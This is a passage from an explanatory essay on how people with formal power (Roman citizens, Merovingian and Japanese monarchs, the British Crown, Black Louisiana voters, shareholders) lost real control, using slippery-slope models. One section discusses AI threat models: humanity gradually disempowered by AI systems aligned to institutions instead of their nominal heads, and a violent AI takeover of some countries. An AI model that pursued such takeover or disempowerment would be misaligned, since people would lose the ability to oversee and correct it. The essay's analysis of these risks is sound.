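so the ban fails. The legislature then requires buyers to take a slow and expensive safety course. Many existing owners accept this, because it seems reasonable and doesn't apply to them. Over the years some owners die or move away, fewer newcomers buy guns, and owners fall to 40% of voters. Opposition is now

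0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 25% = 47%

and the ban passes. The majority changes sides once owners fall below about 45.5% of voters.

Volokh's figures assume a wide gap in opinion between the two groups and a large change in their sizes, so most real steps will have weaker effects. Rules about who may vote shift power most directly. For example, Southern US states passed laws that disenfranchised the Black citizens who would have voted to repeal them. But a new agency or benefit can also shift power by creating employees and recipients who will campaign for it to grow.

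### When does foresight stop the slide?

Voters who can see that a step will make them lose later votes have a reason to refuse it, even when they like the step itself. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin make this argument mathematically in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In their model, everyone knows that today's decision determines who will have the power to make tomorrow's.

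In one of their examples, an elite rules through an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy. But that would give the middle class enough power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. The payoffs below are invented.

| | Elite's yearly payoff | Middle class's yearly payoff | Who decides what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute monarchy | 10 | 2 | Elite |
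| Constitutional monarchy | 12 | 6 | Middle class |
| Democracy | 5 | 9 | Middle class |

A short-sighted elite accepts constitutional monarchy, which raises its payoff from 10 to 12, but ends up with 5 when the middle class gains power and goes further. An elite that looks ahead refuses the first step and stays at 10. The middle class would gladly promise to stop at constitutional monarchy, but the elite doesn't believe it, because the middle class would have no reason to keep the promise once in power. Both sides therefore miss out on an arrangement they prefer to the present one. Volokh calls this loss the slippery slope inefficiency, and suggests that firm constitutional limits can reduce it, because people accept a small step more readily if they know that a court would stop the next one.

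The same reasoning can stop a much longer series of losses. In one example, a staircase has ten steps down, and whoever is in charge at each level would like to go down one step but would hate to go down two. Short-sighted people go all the way to the bottom. We can work out what patient, far-sighted people do by starting at the bottom, where nobody can go any lower. People one step above it go down, because nothing worse can follow. People two steps above it stay put, because going down one step would lead to a second. This pattern repeats all the way up, so every second level is a stopping point and people at the top never move. Wherever they start, far-sighted people go down one step at most. But they all need to know how long the staircase is and to trust everyone below to reason the same way.

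Foresight also depends on the next step coming soon. Suppose the elite values each year's payoff at 95% of the previous year's and expects democracy n years after the constitution. It will refuse the constitution if

10 > 12(1 − 0.95ⁿ) + 5 × 0.95ⁿ

which holds for n up to 24. If democracy is at least 25 years away, the elite takes the extra payoff now and accepts the later loss. Doubt works much like delay. If democracy would either follow at once or never come, the elite accepts the constitution as long as it puts the chance of democracy below 2 in 7, or about 29%. A group that is honestly unsure where a step leads may therefore take it with its eyes open and still lose everything it feared.

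Refusing a small loss also makes sense only if refusal would keep things as they are. Sir Robert Peel opposed the bill that became Britain's Reform Act of 1832 because he thought it would open a door he saw no prospect of closing. Parliament passed it anyway, partly because many members feared a revolution if they didn't. Peel was right that further reform would follow, although the next major extension of the vote didn't come until 1867. An elite that expects refusal to bring 4 a year instead of 10 should accept the constitution, even if it foresees what will follow.

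A large group also needs nearly all its members to look ahead. In Volokh's example, the safety course would fail by 52.5% to 47.5% if everyone who opposed the handgun ban voted against it. If just one in twenty of them overlooked the connection between the course and the ban and voted for the course, it would narrowly pass. Existing owners have little personal reason to think this through, since the course would deter future buyers, who don't yet have a stake in the vote.

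A veto is no use against drift because there is no proposal to refuse. Updating the rule requires a majority, and far-sighted people who benefit from the drift will try to prevent one from forming. Since 2009, the easiest course for a senator who wants a lower minimum wage has been to leave the law alone.

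## How did monarchs keep their titles and lose their power?

Kings and emperors had far more means of resisting than minimum-wage workers do, yet Frankish, Japanese and British monarchs kept their thrones for generations while others governed. Rome's citizens and Senate lost power in a similar way when one man took over the powers of the Republic's offices, which continued to exist.

### Rome under Augustus

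Under the Roman Republic, assemblies of citizens passed every law and elected every magistrate (Rathbone, 2019, *The creation of the Principate*). Two consuls ran the state for a year at a time. The Senate, mostly former magistrates who sat for life, could formally only advise the consuls, but it appointed provincial governors. Those governors commanded armies, and in the first century BC several generals used their armies to fight one another for control of Rome.

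Octavian, Julius Caesar's adopted son, won the last of these wars at Actium in 31 BC and was left with the only large army. At the victory procession two years later, the magistrates followed him into the city. By custom they should have walked in front, according to the Classical Association's *Ancient History A Level Roman Period Study Timespan 1* (2026).

In January 27 BC Octavian offered to give everything back. In *Roman History*, the historian Cassius Dio has him tell the senators that he is returning the army, the laws and the provinces to them, even though his army is loyal and strong and he has money and allies. Dio composed the speech himself more than two centuries later. Cooley, in *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, warns that Dio wanted to portray a model ruler and saw the period from a third-century perspective. But the outcome is not in doubt. The senators urged Octavian to stay, and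 he handed back the peaceful provinces but kept the frontier ones, where most of the legions were, at first for ten years. One of the first results was double pay for his bodyguard, according to the summary of Dio in USC's *Settlement of 28 27BC Sources*. The Senate also gave him the name Augustus.

In a second settlement, in 23 BC, Augustus resigned the consulship. He had held it every year since Actium, which left only one of the two top posts for other ambitious men. In exchange he received a military command that outranked every governor's and, for life, the power of a tribune without the office. Tribunes had protected ordinary citizens against magistrates, and they could veto almost any public act, summon the Senate and propose laws. *Augustan Charisma and Its Transfer* calls this power the foundation of the emperor's unique legal authority, and notes that it was contrary to the tribunes'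 purpose.

Augustus left an account of his career, *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*, to be displayed at his tomb. In it he wrote that he stood above everyone in rank but held no more power than his colleagues in each office. This is close to true if each office is counted separately. His fellow consul had the same consular powers as he did, but commanded no legions on the Rhine, had no tribune's veto, and left office at the end of the year.

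The Latin word behind "rank" is *auctoritas*, which means something like prestige or influence, and many historians have treated the passage as Augustus's own theory of how he ruled. *Reconsidering the Auctoritas of Augustus* (2013) disputes this, because no other ancient source repeats the idea and the passage probably alludes to a specific event in 28 BC, when Augustus became the senator entitled to speak first. The article also quotes the historian John Scheid, who argues that Romans always connected *auctoritas* with institutional power, and that the emperor's also rested on his wealth and huge following. If Scheid is right, Augustus's influence depended on his power, and people deferred to him because of what he could do for them or to them.

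Tacitus, writing about a century later, observed that when Augustus died in AD 14, officials still had their old titles and hardly anyone was left who had seen the Republic. A forty-year-old Roman that year had never known a consul who could defy Augustus, and so had little to compare the present with. *The Return of the King* (Malloch 2022) rejects the common view that Tacitus's opening sketch of Roman history introduces a theme of appearance versus reality, so Tacitus may not have meant the remark about titles as an accusation. Dio wrote more bluntly that the offices survived but the power of the people and Senate had passed entirely to Augustus, and that this was properly called monarchy.

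The last right that citizens lost was the right to elect magistrates. Augustus had recommended candidates, and a law of AD 5 let a select group of senators and wealthy citizens vote first, signalling to the rest whom to choose. In AD 14, under his successor Tiberius, the choice of magistrates moved from the assembly to the Senate. According to Tacitus, the people protested only with idle talk, and the senators were glad to escape the cost and indignity of canvassing. Tiberius limited himself to recommending four candidates whom the Senate could not refuse. Citizens kept assembling to approve the results, and Dio reports that they still did so in his own day.

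The voters seem to have already lost control by then. In 19 BC Egnatius Rufus, who had made himself popular by organising a fire brigade, tried to stand for consul. The consul in charge swore not to announce Egnatius as the winner even if the people elected him, and the authorities later had him executed for conspiracy. But three years earlier crowds had rioted to make Augustus dictator, a post he refused. So on most matters the voters were probably lucky in Barry's sense, since they got the ruler they wanted but could not have got another.

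Augustus won his position by force, and everyone knew that he still had the legions. But from 27 BC he extended his powers by votes and resignations, and he never had to march on Rome again.

### The Merovingian kings and their mayors

The Merovingian family ruled the Franks, in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany, from the late fifth century until 751. Kings led the army, judged disputes and granted land and offices. The mayor of the palace originally managed the royal household.

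Einhard's *The Life of Charlemagne* gives the classic description of the last Merovingian kings. The king sat on the throne with his long hair and beard and received ambassadors, but he gave them answers that the mayor of the palace had suggested or even dictated. He owned one estate with a small income and otherwise lived on an allowance that the mayor could change at will. He travelled to the yearly assembly in an ox-cart. The mayor planned and carried out everything else, at home and abroad.

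Einhard was not neutral. He says in his preface that Charlemagne looked after him from childhood and that it would be ungrateful not to write about the king's life, and Charlemagne's father, Pippin, was the mayor who deposed the last Merovingian king. The medievalist Brittain points out that the Merovingians had reigned for about three centuries, so the new dynasty needed to justify removing them, which it did by portraying their kings as useless. McKitterick (2000), in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, adds that later writers also distorted these events to fit their own constitutional arguments.

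Earlier evidence suggests that these kings still had real power. The *Liber Historiae Francorum*, a chronicle from 727, contains no feeble kings and no hostility between king and mayor. It describes a warrior nobility that chose kings from the legitimate family and helped them govern by giving counsel. Around 710 King Childebert III gave judgment for the abbey of Saint-Denis against his own mayor, a son of the most powerful man in the kingdom, which a powerless king could hardly have done.

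The steps are still reasonably clear. After 639 several kings inherited as children, so someone had to govern for them. The mayor controlled who saw the king and who received royal land, so the post became worth fighting for. Pippin's grandfather, also called Pippin, defeated a rival faction in 687 and took charge of both the king and the government. His son Charles Martel won another civil war after 714. When the king died in 737, Charles ruled without appointing another until his own death in 741.

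When his sons faced revolts, they decided they needed a king after all, and in 743 they put Childeric III on the throne. Presumably they hoped that nobles who would not obey a mayor in his own name might obey him in a king's. The family also had reason to be wary of taking the throne, because rivals had killed an ancestor who made his own son king in the 650s. By 751 Pippin felt secure enough to try again. According to annals from his family's court, he asked the pope whether it was right that the kings of the Franks had no royal power, and the pope said it was not. Historians disagree about how much the pope was involved. The Franks made Pippin king and sent Childeric to a monastery with his hair cut off.

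Einhard is therefore probably right about Childeric but unfair to some of his predecessors. Royal control seems to have collapsed mainly between 714 and 737, faster than Einhard implies when he describes the dynasty as "long since" without strength. Those years were violent, but most of the fighting was between noble factions competing to control the king, who lost power whichever faction won.

### Figureheads stacked on figureheads in Japan

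Japanese emperors appointed officials, conferred ranks and issued the edicts that made other people's acts lawful. From the ninth century, the Fujiwara family gained control of these decisions by marrying its daughters to emperors. Imperial children usually grew up in their mother's household, so a Fujiwara whose daughter had a son by the emperor could bring up the next emperor. In 858 a boy of eight came to the throne, and his maternal grandfather, Fujiwara no Yoshifusa, governed for him, later with the title of regent. Yoshifusa's successors arranged to be regents for adult emperors too. The most powerful of them, Michinaga, was grandfather to three emperors. The Fujiwara removed rivals by having them accused and exiled, but they never fought a war against an emperor.

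The Fujiwara method failed when their daughters had no sons. In 1068 an emperor whose mother was an imperial princess came to the throne. His son Shirakawa abdicated in favour of a child in 1086 and then ran the court from retirement until he died in 1129. He used the Fujiwara technique, but through the father's side of the family rather than the mother's. The imperial house thus recovered much of its lost power without a battle, although the reigning emperor did not. The Fujiwara kept the regency, which was by then mostly an honour.

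Retired emperors and nobles then brought warriors into their quarrels over the succession, and by 1185 one warrior, Minamoto no Yoritomo, had defeated all the others. The court gave him the right to place his own men on estates across the country and, in 1192, the title of shogun, or supreme military commander. After his death his widow's family, the Hōjō, became regents for the shoguns. When an assassin killed the last shogun of Yoritomo's line in 1219, the Hōjō brought a Fujiwara infant from Kyoto to replace him, and they later chose imperial princes as shoguns.

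By 1260 there were six positions at the top.

| Position | Who held it | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|
| Emperor | Kameyama, aged about eleven | Performed rituals and gave edicts their validity |
| Emperor's regent | A Fujiwara | Kept the title with which his ancestors had governed |
| Retired emperor | Go-Saga, Kameyama's father | Ran the court, within limits that the Hōjō set |
| Shogun | Prince Munetaka, another of Go-Saga's sons | Lent his name to the warrior government |
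| Shogun's regent | Hōjō Nagatoki | Signed the warrior government's orders |
| Head of the Hōjō family | Hōjō Tokiyori, a former regent | Made the main decisions, although he had retired |

Each group that gained control needed the title above it. The Hōjō were too minor a family to plausibly become shoguns themselves, but they could give orders on a shogun's behalf, and a shogun needed an emperor to appoint him. It was also convenient for the title holder to be young. The Hōjō sent Munetaka back to Kyoto in 1266, when he was 24, and replaced him with his two-year-old son.

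In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba declared the Hōjō regent an outlaw and called on the country's warriors to destroy him. Go-Toba had the formal authority to do this, and the Hōjō had no comparable title. But most of the eastern warriors owed their land to the military government, and they followed the Hōjō. Their army took Kyoto in about a month. The Hōjō exiled Go-Toba to a remote island, removed the child emperor and confiscated some 3,000 estates from Go-Toba's supporters. The court lost much of what it still controlled, and from then on the Hōjō had the final say on who became emperor.

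A century later another emperor, Go-Daigo, succeeded where Go-Toba had failed, because important generals changed sides. They destroyed the Hōjō in 1333, and Go-Daigo ruled in person for about three years. Then one of those generals, Ashikaga Takauji, turned against him and founded a new line of shoguns. Go-Daigo had enough authority as emperor to unite the Hōjō's enemies, but not enough to keep their support once they wanted different things.

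In 1615 the Tokugawa shoguns issued seventeen written regulations for the imperial court, the first of which required the emperor to devote himself to learning. Others covered court ranks, appointments, dress and the purple robes that emperors granted to eminent monks. When Emperor Go-Mizunoo kept granting robes without consulting the shogun's officials, they cancelled the grants in 1627, and he abdicated two years later. Unlike the earlier losses of power, the regulations openly restricted what the emperor could do, but they came more than seven centuries after the first Fujiwara regent, when emperors had little power left. Emperors still appointed each shogun until 1868, when the shogunate's opponents overthrew it in the emperor's name.

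### The British Crown

English kings first accepted limits on their power under armed pressure. *Charles I*, a study of the king whom Parliament's supporters executed in 1649, traces these limits to Magna Carta, a civil war peace treaty that restricted the king's power to tax. James II fled in 1688 when a Dutch army landed and his officers deserted. His successors had to summon Parliament every year because it now funded the army only for short periods.

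In *Endogenous Political Legitimacy*, the economists Greif and Rubin trace constitutional government to an earlier and more peaceful change under the Tudors. They argue that Henry VIII's break with Rome weakened the Church as a source of royal legitimacy, so the Crown came to rely more on Parliament to make its acts acceptable. Henry also settled his own succession by statute, which showed his subjects that a statute could determine who inherited the throne.

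After 1689 the monarch could still refuse bills, choose ministers and dismiss them. Queen Anne was the last to refuse a bill, in March 1708. It would have created a militia in Scotland, and her ministers advised her to refuse it because a French fleet was on its way there and they feared that the militia might join the invaders. Since the decision was theirs, the veto is poor evidence of whether she could have defied them.

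Conflicts over ministers and major laws are more informative, because monarchs and politicians did want different things.

| Year | What the monarch did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1783 | George III dismissed a ministry with a majority in the Commons | His choice, William Pitt, won the next election and governed for 17 years |
| 1801 | George III refused to let Catholics sit in Parliament | Pitt resigned, and Catholics waited until 1829 |
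| 1829 | George IV objected to the same measure | The ministers resigned, he could find no others, and he recalled them that evening |
| 1832 | William IV refused to create enough new lords to pass the Reform Bill | The ministers resigned, no one else could form a government, and he gave way within ten days |
| 1834 | William IV removed Lord Melbourne's ministry | His choice, Sir Robert Peel, failed to win a majority and resigned after about four months |

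William had the same power to dismiss ministers in 1834 as his father had in 1783, but the new minister was less likely to find a majority. In the eighteenth century governments could offer many members of Parliament paid posts and pensions, and they influenced elections in small boroughs, so a minister with the king's backing almost always won. Economy measures from the 1780s abolished many of those posts, and the Reform Act of 1832 abolished many of those boroughs. Members also became more loyal to their parties. These changes removed the means by which the king had made his choice of minister effective, though hardly anyone had designed them to take that choice away.

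Even then the monarch kept some power. In 1839 Peel, who lacked a majority, wanted Queen Victoria to replace ladies of her household. She refused, and he declined to take office. Melbourne stayed on as prime minister for two more years. When Peel won an election in 1841, she had to accept him.

In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot divided the constitution into "dignified" parts, led by the Queen, which win the population's reverence, and "efficient" parts, led by the Cabinet, which govern. He thought the dignified parts were useful because people obeyed the government more readily when they thought of it as the Queen's, and many did not realise who was really in charge. "A Republic has insinuated itself beneath the folds of a Monarchy", he wrote. He said the monarch had three rights, to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. Victoria's letters, which he had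 not seen, later showed that she pressed ministers much harder than that on appointments and foreign policy.

Jan Kulveit, writing about gradual disempowerment, uses Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, as a present-day example. It descends from bodies that have collected customs since the thirteenth century. In 1275 Edward I introduced a duty on exported wool and borrowed against the income to fund his wars. Today the service raises more than £800 billion a year in the King's name, but he neither sets the rates nor decides how to spend the money. The grant that pays for his official duties is less than a thousandth of the total.

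### Did kings yield only to violence?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and concentrated power, argued that ordinary citizens might lose influence to AI, but that the people with formal power over the state would keep it as long as their AI systems were aligned. In response, Kulveit asked why formal power should go on producing real power, when so much in Britain happens in the King's name without his deciding it.

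A commenter in the same discussion objected that kings had not given up power peacefully. Charles I and Louis XVI of France were executed, James II was deposed, and George III lost America in a war. The commenter argued that British monarchs gave up the rest of their power only after this, to keep their castles and their lives. On this view, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries, after which the others surrendered without a fight. That is close to the older scenario of sudden takeover that Kulveit and his colleagues were trying to get away from.

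The historical record supports much of this. Actium, the Hōjō victory of 1221 and the English wars of the seventeenth century each decided which side would dominate for generations. Some of the peaceful concessions were also partly due to fear. Ministers feared civil war in Ireland in 1829 and revolution in England in 1832. Even the cuts to royal patronage gained support because of Britain's defeat in America.

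Fear can explain why a ruler chooses not to resist, but it can't easily explain why a ruler resists and fails for some other reason. William IV changed his ministers in 1834. Nobody took up arms, and the attempt failed because Peel could not win enough votes in the Commons. William's father, George III, had done much the same in 1783 and succeeded, although Charles I had been executed more than a century earlier. The two attempts ended differently because of changes in elections, posts and parties.

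In Japan, the Fujiwara controlled emperors for about two centuries without defeating one in battle, and retired emperors took that control back by similar means. Hōjō Tokiyori later retired as regent but kept giving orders, which made his successor a figurehead. The transfer of elections in Rome in AD 14 caused no fighting either, though the emperor had some 25 legions and so had little need to make threats.

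That last case shows how hard it is to prove that force played no part. A successful threat can prevent fighting, so a peaceful century may only mean that everybody knew who would win. Studying only the monarchies that survived also exaggerates how often monarchs lost power quietly, because those overthrown in revolutions, as in France and Russia, usually lost their titles too.

According to another reply in the discussion, medieval kings may have claimed complete power, but they depended on great landowners. The landowners obeyed because they needed someone to settle their disputes, and they could remove a king they disliked. If so, some kings had less power to lose than their titles suggest. The Frankish chronicle of 727 describes roughly this kind of monarchy.

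The objection is strongest as an explanation of how a new group first gains control. It is much weaker at explaining how holders of a title may go on losing control for a century or more afterwards, through marriages, budgets and elections. The Frankish wars are also hard to classify as either a violent takeover or quiet drift, because the nobles who fought them were mostly fighting one another. A holder of formal authority can therefore lose control amid a great deal of violence without anyone rebelling against him.

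None of this refutes Davidson directly, because his claim assumes aligned AI, whereas the mayors, regents and party leaders all had ambitions of their own. A mayor who wanted whatever Childeric wanted might have left him in charge. Kulveit answers that AI systems working for a government would probably be aligned to the institution and its interests rather than to its nominal head. Tax officials already behave this way. They are not plotting against the King, but they would refuse if he asked them to lower the duty on wine.

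## How did voters, shareholders and landholders lose control of what was legally theirs?

Voters, shareholders and landholders have all lost control of things that remained legally theirs. Large groups like these have to agree on what they want and then act together, whereas a king who wants to defy his ministers only has to make up his own mind. A group that does manage to act together usually has far more leverage than a king. Humanity as a whole would be in the same position as these large groups.

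### Black voters in Louisiana

In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which is still in force, banned the federal government and the states from denying anyone the vote because of race. At first, turnout among Black men in the South approached 90% in many elections, according to the legal scholar Pildes in *Democracy, Anti-Democracy, and the Canon*. More than 1,400 Black people held public office during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when federal troops occupied the South, according to *Civil Rights in America* (Salvatore, Foley and colleagues, 2007).

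White opponents responded with violence. At Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873 they killed dozens of Black men, many of whom had surrendered. Estimates of the death toll differ. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), put it at 59, while Pildes gives at least 105. In 1876 armed members of the White League, a white supremacist organisation, policed the state's election, and the troops left the following year. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, in *With Liberty and Justice for All* (1959), lists quieter methods white Southerners used, such as falsifying vote counts, suddenly moving polling places and making illegal arrests the day before an election.

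Even so, two-thirds of adult Black men voted in the presidential election of 1880, and in 1888 Louisiana's rolls still listed slightly more Black voters than white. But a name on the roll was weak evidence of control. In 1896 Governor Murphy Foster ran for re-election on a white supremacist platform and won his largest majorities in the parishes (Louisiana's counties) with the most Black voters on the rolls. Those voters are unlikely to have chosen him freely. Officials also padded the rolls, probably to hide ballot-stuffing, and by January 1897 the rolls listed more white voters than the state had white men of voting age.

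Black votes still mattered when white factions disagreed. In 1896, Republicans united against Foster with the Populists, a party that grew out of a farmers' protest movement. New registration laws then took effect, and in February 1898 a convention met to write a new state constitution. Its president later told the delegates that their plan let white men vote and stopped Black men from voting, and asked, "isn't that what we came here for?"

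The new voting rules did not mention race. An applicant had to pass a literacy test by filling in a form without help, or own property worth $300. A man who met neither condition could still register if he, his father or his grandfather had been entitled to vote by the start of 1867, when Black men in Louisiana could not vote. This "grandfather clause" applied for only three and a half months. 64 Parishes, an online encyclopaedia of Louisiana, notes that 111 Black men used it by declaring that their fathers were white voters. Louisiana also charged a poll tax, a fixed fee for voting, of one dollar. Alabama charged $1.50 a year and unpaid years accumulated, so a man who had missed ten years had to pay $15 before he could vote.

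Pildes reports estimates by the historian J. Morgan Kousser of the share of adult men on Louisiana's rolls.

| 1 January | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | 93.0% | 96.3% |
| 1897 | 95.6% | 103.2% |
| 1898 | 9.5% | 46.6% |
| 1902 | 2.9% | 58.9% |
| 1904 | 1.1% | 52.5% |

The number of Black voters on the rolls fell from 130,344 in January 1897 to 5,320 in March 1900 and about 1,000 in 1904. *The Louisiana Story*, a later report by the Commission on Civil Rights, gives a figure of 12,902 for 1 January 1898. About 94% of the fall between 1897 and 1900 therefore came before the convention met, although some of the names that disappeared had presumably been false. The registration laws caused most of the fall, though accounts such as the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day May 12, 1898* attribute it to the new constitution. The constitution made the fall harder to reverse and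 let many white men back onto the rolls, where their number rose from 74,133 in January 1898 to 125,437 in March 1900.

The few Black voters who remained had little influence over who took office. Democrats won almost every election in the South, so the party's primary in effect decided the winner, and the party did not admit Black members. The Supreme Court rejected one version of this "white primary" in 1927, but Texas Democrats kept using other versions until 1953. Louisiana's registrars then relied on a rule requiring applicants to explain a passage of the constitution to the registrar's satisfaction. *Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White, 2021) found that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in parishes that used this test, while white registration hardly changed.

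Black citizens tried to enforce their rights. Jackson Giles had voted in Montgomery, Alabama, for thirty years when registrars turned him away under the state's new constitution. He sued on behalf of more than 5,000 others, and the educator Booker T. Washington, who publicly advised Black people to accept segregation, secretly paid for the case. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled against Giles, six to three. Justice Holmes reasoned that if the whole system was a fraud, as Giles said, the Court could not take part in the fraud by adding him to the list of voters. He added that if most white people meant to stop Black people from voting, a court order would achieve nothing, so Giles should turn to the state or to Congress.

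The House of Representatives had set aside more than thirty Southern election results since 1869, but in 1904 it declined to act against South Carolina's constitution and left the question to the courts. The Fourteenth Amendment required a state that kept men from voting to lose seats in the House, but Salvatore and colleagues note that nobody ever enforced this.

This case is close to the abolition of a right, because a man the registrar rejected could not legally vote. The guarantee in the federal Constitution remained, but the people it protected could not get anyone in power to enforce it.

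### Why a new right may change so little

Southern landowners lost the Civil War and could no longer enslave people, yet for decades afterwards they kept large plantations and a poorly paid workforce. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models how this could happen. In each period, an elite and a much larger group of citizens compete for power, and the winner chooses both the economic rules and the next period's political system. The elite can gain de facto power by spending money on lobbying, bribery or armed men. The citizens' power varies with how well they organise, and democracy gives them a fixed legal advantage.

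In the model, citizens spend nothing on influence because each has too little at stake. Suppose that holding down wages moves $1 million a year from 100,000 workers to 100 landowners. Each worker loses $10 and each landowner gains $10,000. If a dollar buys the same influence whoever spends it, spending one benefits a landowner a thousand times as much as a worker.

A simplified version with invented numbers treats the elite as a single person who spends S. The voters' legal advantage is η, and the elite gains G if it wins. The citizens' own strength is random and averages 1. If it follows an exponential distribution, the elite wins with probability 1 − e^−(S − η) whenever S is greater than η. The elite spends up to the point where a little more spending costs as much as it brings in:

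G × e^−(S − η) = 1

This gives S = η + ln G, so the elite wins with probability 1 − 1/G. For a given G, that probability doesn't depend on η, because the elite spends exactly enough extra to cancel the voters' advantage. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

Stronger voting rights can make the elite more likely to win, because an elite that wins can abolish democracy and avoid the extra spending in the next period. If winning is worth 5 immediately, the extra spending is η, and the elite values next period's savings at half their amount, then the total gain from winning is G = 5 + η/2.

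| Voters' legal advantage (η) | Elite's spending under democracy | Elite's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 83% |
| 4 | 5.9 | 86% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

Once the advantage passes about 4.1, the elite can expect to lose more than it gains by fighting, so it gives up and democracy becomes permanent. A moderately strong right may therefore do voters no good until it is strengthened somewhat further.

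In an extension of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, changing the political system takes more power than changing the economic rules. Democracy may then last for a long time while the elite gets the labour policies it wants, and under some assumptions the elite gets them more often than it would without democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy. Citizens still prefer it to having no democracy, because they can choose public services that benefit them.

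The exact cancellation depends on strong assumptions. The elite offsets only part of the voters' advantage if its money is less effective under democracy, or if each extra unit of influence costs more than the last. The paper uses the South as an illustration rather than a test.

Louisiana fits the model only partly, because the model divides people by wealth but not by race. According to Pildes, wealthy landowners typically led the campaigns for the new Southern constitutions and also wanted to weaken poor white voters, which fits the model well. But Louisiana's grandfather clause let poor white men back onto the voter rolls while keeping out Black men who were just as poor, which a conflict between rich and poor doesn't explain.

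### Elected leaders and the case of Hungary

A government can also reduce voters' control without removing anyone from the electoral rolls. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) uses the term "executive aggrandizement" for cases in which elected leaders legally weaken the checks on their power one by one. This has become more common as coups against democracies and blatant election-day fraud have become rarer. In Turkey, for example, voters approved constitutional changes in 2010 that let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the constitutional court. After a 2014 law gave the justice minister more power over the judiciary, more than 3,000 sitting judges lost their posts within six months. Leaders can present such changes as the will of the people because voters or their representatives approved them.

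*Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015), by the legal scholar Ozan Varol, describes how authoritarian leaders use the law to sue critics for libel, prosecute opponents for tax offences, and rewrite election rules in their own favour. Established democracies have similar laws, so a government can defend each measure by citing one of those countries. Its critics have to show that the measures are harmful in combination, which is harder to explain.

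*Democracy in Trouble* compares countries where democracy broke down in this way with similar countries where it survived. It finds that leaders often target the media, civil society and the courts, and that where democracy survived, the leader had usually made serious mistakes.

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in parliament in April 2010. Two-thirds of the seats was enough to change the constitution, so they could replace it without any other party's support. The new constitution took effect in 2012.

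Fidesz began with the courts. Parliament ended the opposition's say in nominating constitutional judges and later enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15. When the court struck down a retroactive tax in 2010, parliament took away most of its power to review laws on taxes and the budget. By 2013 Fidesz had chosen most of its judges. Parliament also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out roughly a tenth of them. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled against this in November 2012, but by then other judges had taken many of the senior posts.

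The governing majority chose every member of Hungary's new Media Council, which supervised broadcasters. State advertising went mainly to pro-government outlets. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 outlets donated them to a single pro-government foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. Critical websites and some independent broadcasters kept operating, so Hungarians who looked for other views could find them. But in the 2022 campaign the opposition's candidate for prime minister got only five minutes on public television.

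The electoral law of 2011 cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, of which 106 went to the winners of single districts and the rest to party lists. It redrew the districts and abolished the second round of voting, which had let opposition parties unite behind the stronger candidate. Votes for losing candidates already counted towards their parties' lists, and the law added the winner's surplus, meaning the votes beyond those needed to beat the runner-up. If three candidates get 20,000, 12,000 and 8,000 votes, the losers' lists receive 12,000 and 8,000 votes, while the winner's party gets the seat and almost 8,000 list votes.

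In 2014 Fidesz won 45% of the vote and 133 of 199 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. About six of those seats came from the winner's bonus.

It is less clear that Hungarian voters had lost control. Fidesz won 54% of the vote in 2022, so many voters had the government they wanted. If most had wanted a different one, they would have needed a larger majority than before 2010 to elect it, and opposition parties that disliked each other would have had to agree on candidates. That was difficult but possible. In 2019 the opposition united behind one candidate for mayor of Budapest and won, although the government later took away some of the cities' revenue. Hungary up to 2025 is therefore better evidence that a government can make it harder for voters to exercise control than that it can remove their control.

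### Shareholders and their managers

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint its managers. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means asked who chose the directors in practice at the 200 largest US companies outside banking. These 200 companies held about half the assets of all US non-banking companies.

| Who had control | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their assets |
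|---|---|---|
| The managers | 44% | 58% |
| Someone using a legal device, such as special voting shares | 21% | 22% |
| The holder of a large minority stake | 23% | 14% |
| The owner of most or nearly all of the shares | 11% | 6% |

The remaining 1% were in receivership.

Managers gained control mainly because companies had so many owners. The Pennsylvania Railroad had around 200,000 shareholders, and the largest held about a third of 1% of the shares. Few of them could travel to the annual meeting, so the company sent out forms, called proxies, that let them authorise someone else to vote for them. The managers chose that person, and the company paid the postage. A shareholder could sign the form, which usually meant supporting the managers' candidates, or throw it away.

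A shareholder who wanted different directors had to find and persuade the other owners, who would get most of the benefit. Someone with 0.3% of the shares who spent $100,000 on a campaign would break even only if it raised the company's value by about $33 million.

Berle and Means describe an open conflict in 1929, when John D. Rockefeller Jr. wanted to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana. He had about 15% of the shares and a famous name, but still needed an expensive campaign to win, which most shareholders could not have afforded.

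Later researchers disagreed about how common management control was. Robert Larner found in 1966 that it had spread to about 84% of the 200 largest companies, even though he required a smaller stake than Berle and Means had to count an owner as in control. But in 1974 the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin pointed out that Berle and Means had firm evidence of management control for only 22% of their companies, and had presumed it for others where they could find no dominant owner. Such an owner can be hard to find because families sometimes hold shares through several trusts and companies.

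Managers gained control of many large American companies, though probably fewer than Berle and Means claimed. Rafael La Porta and colleagues showed in 1999 that a family or the state usually controlled large companies in most other rich countries.

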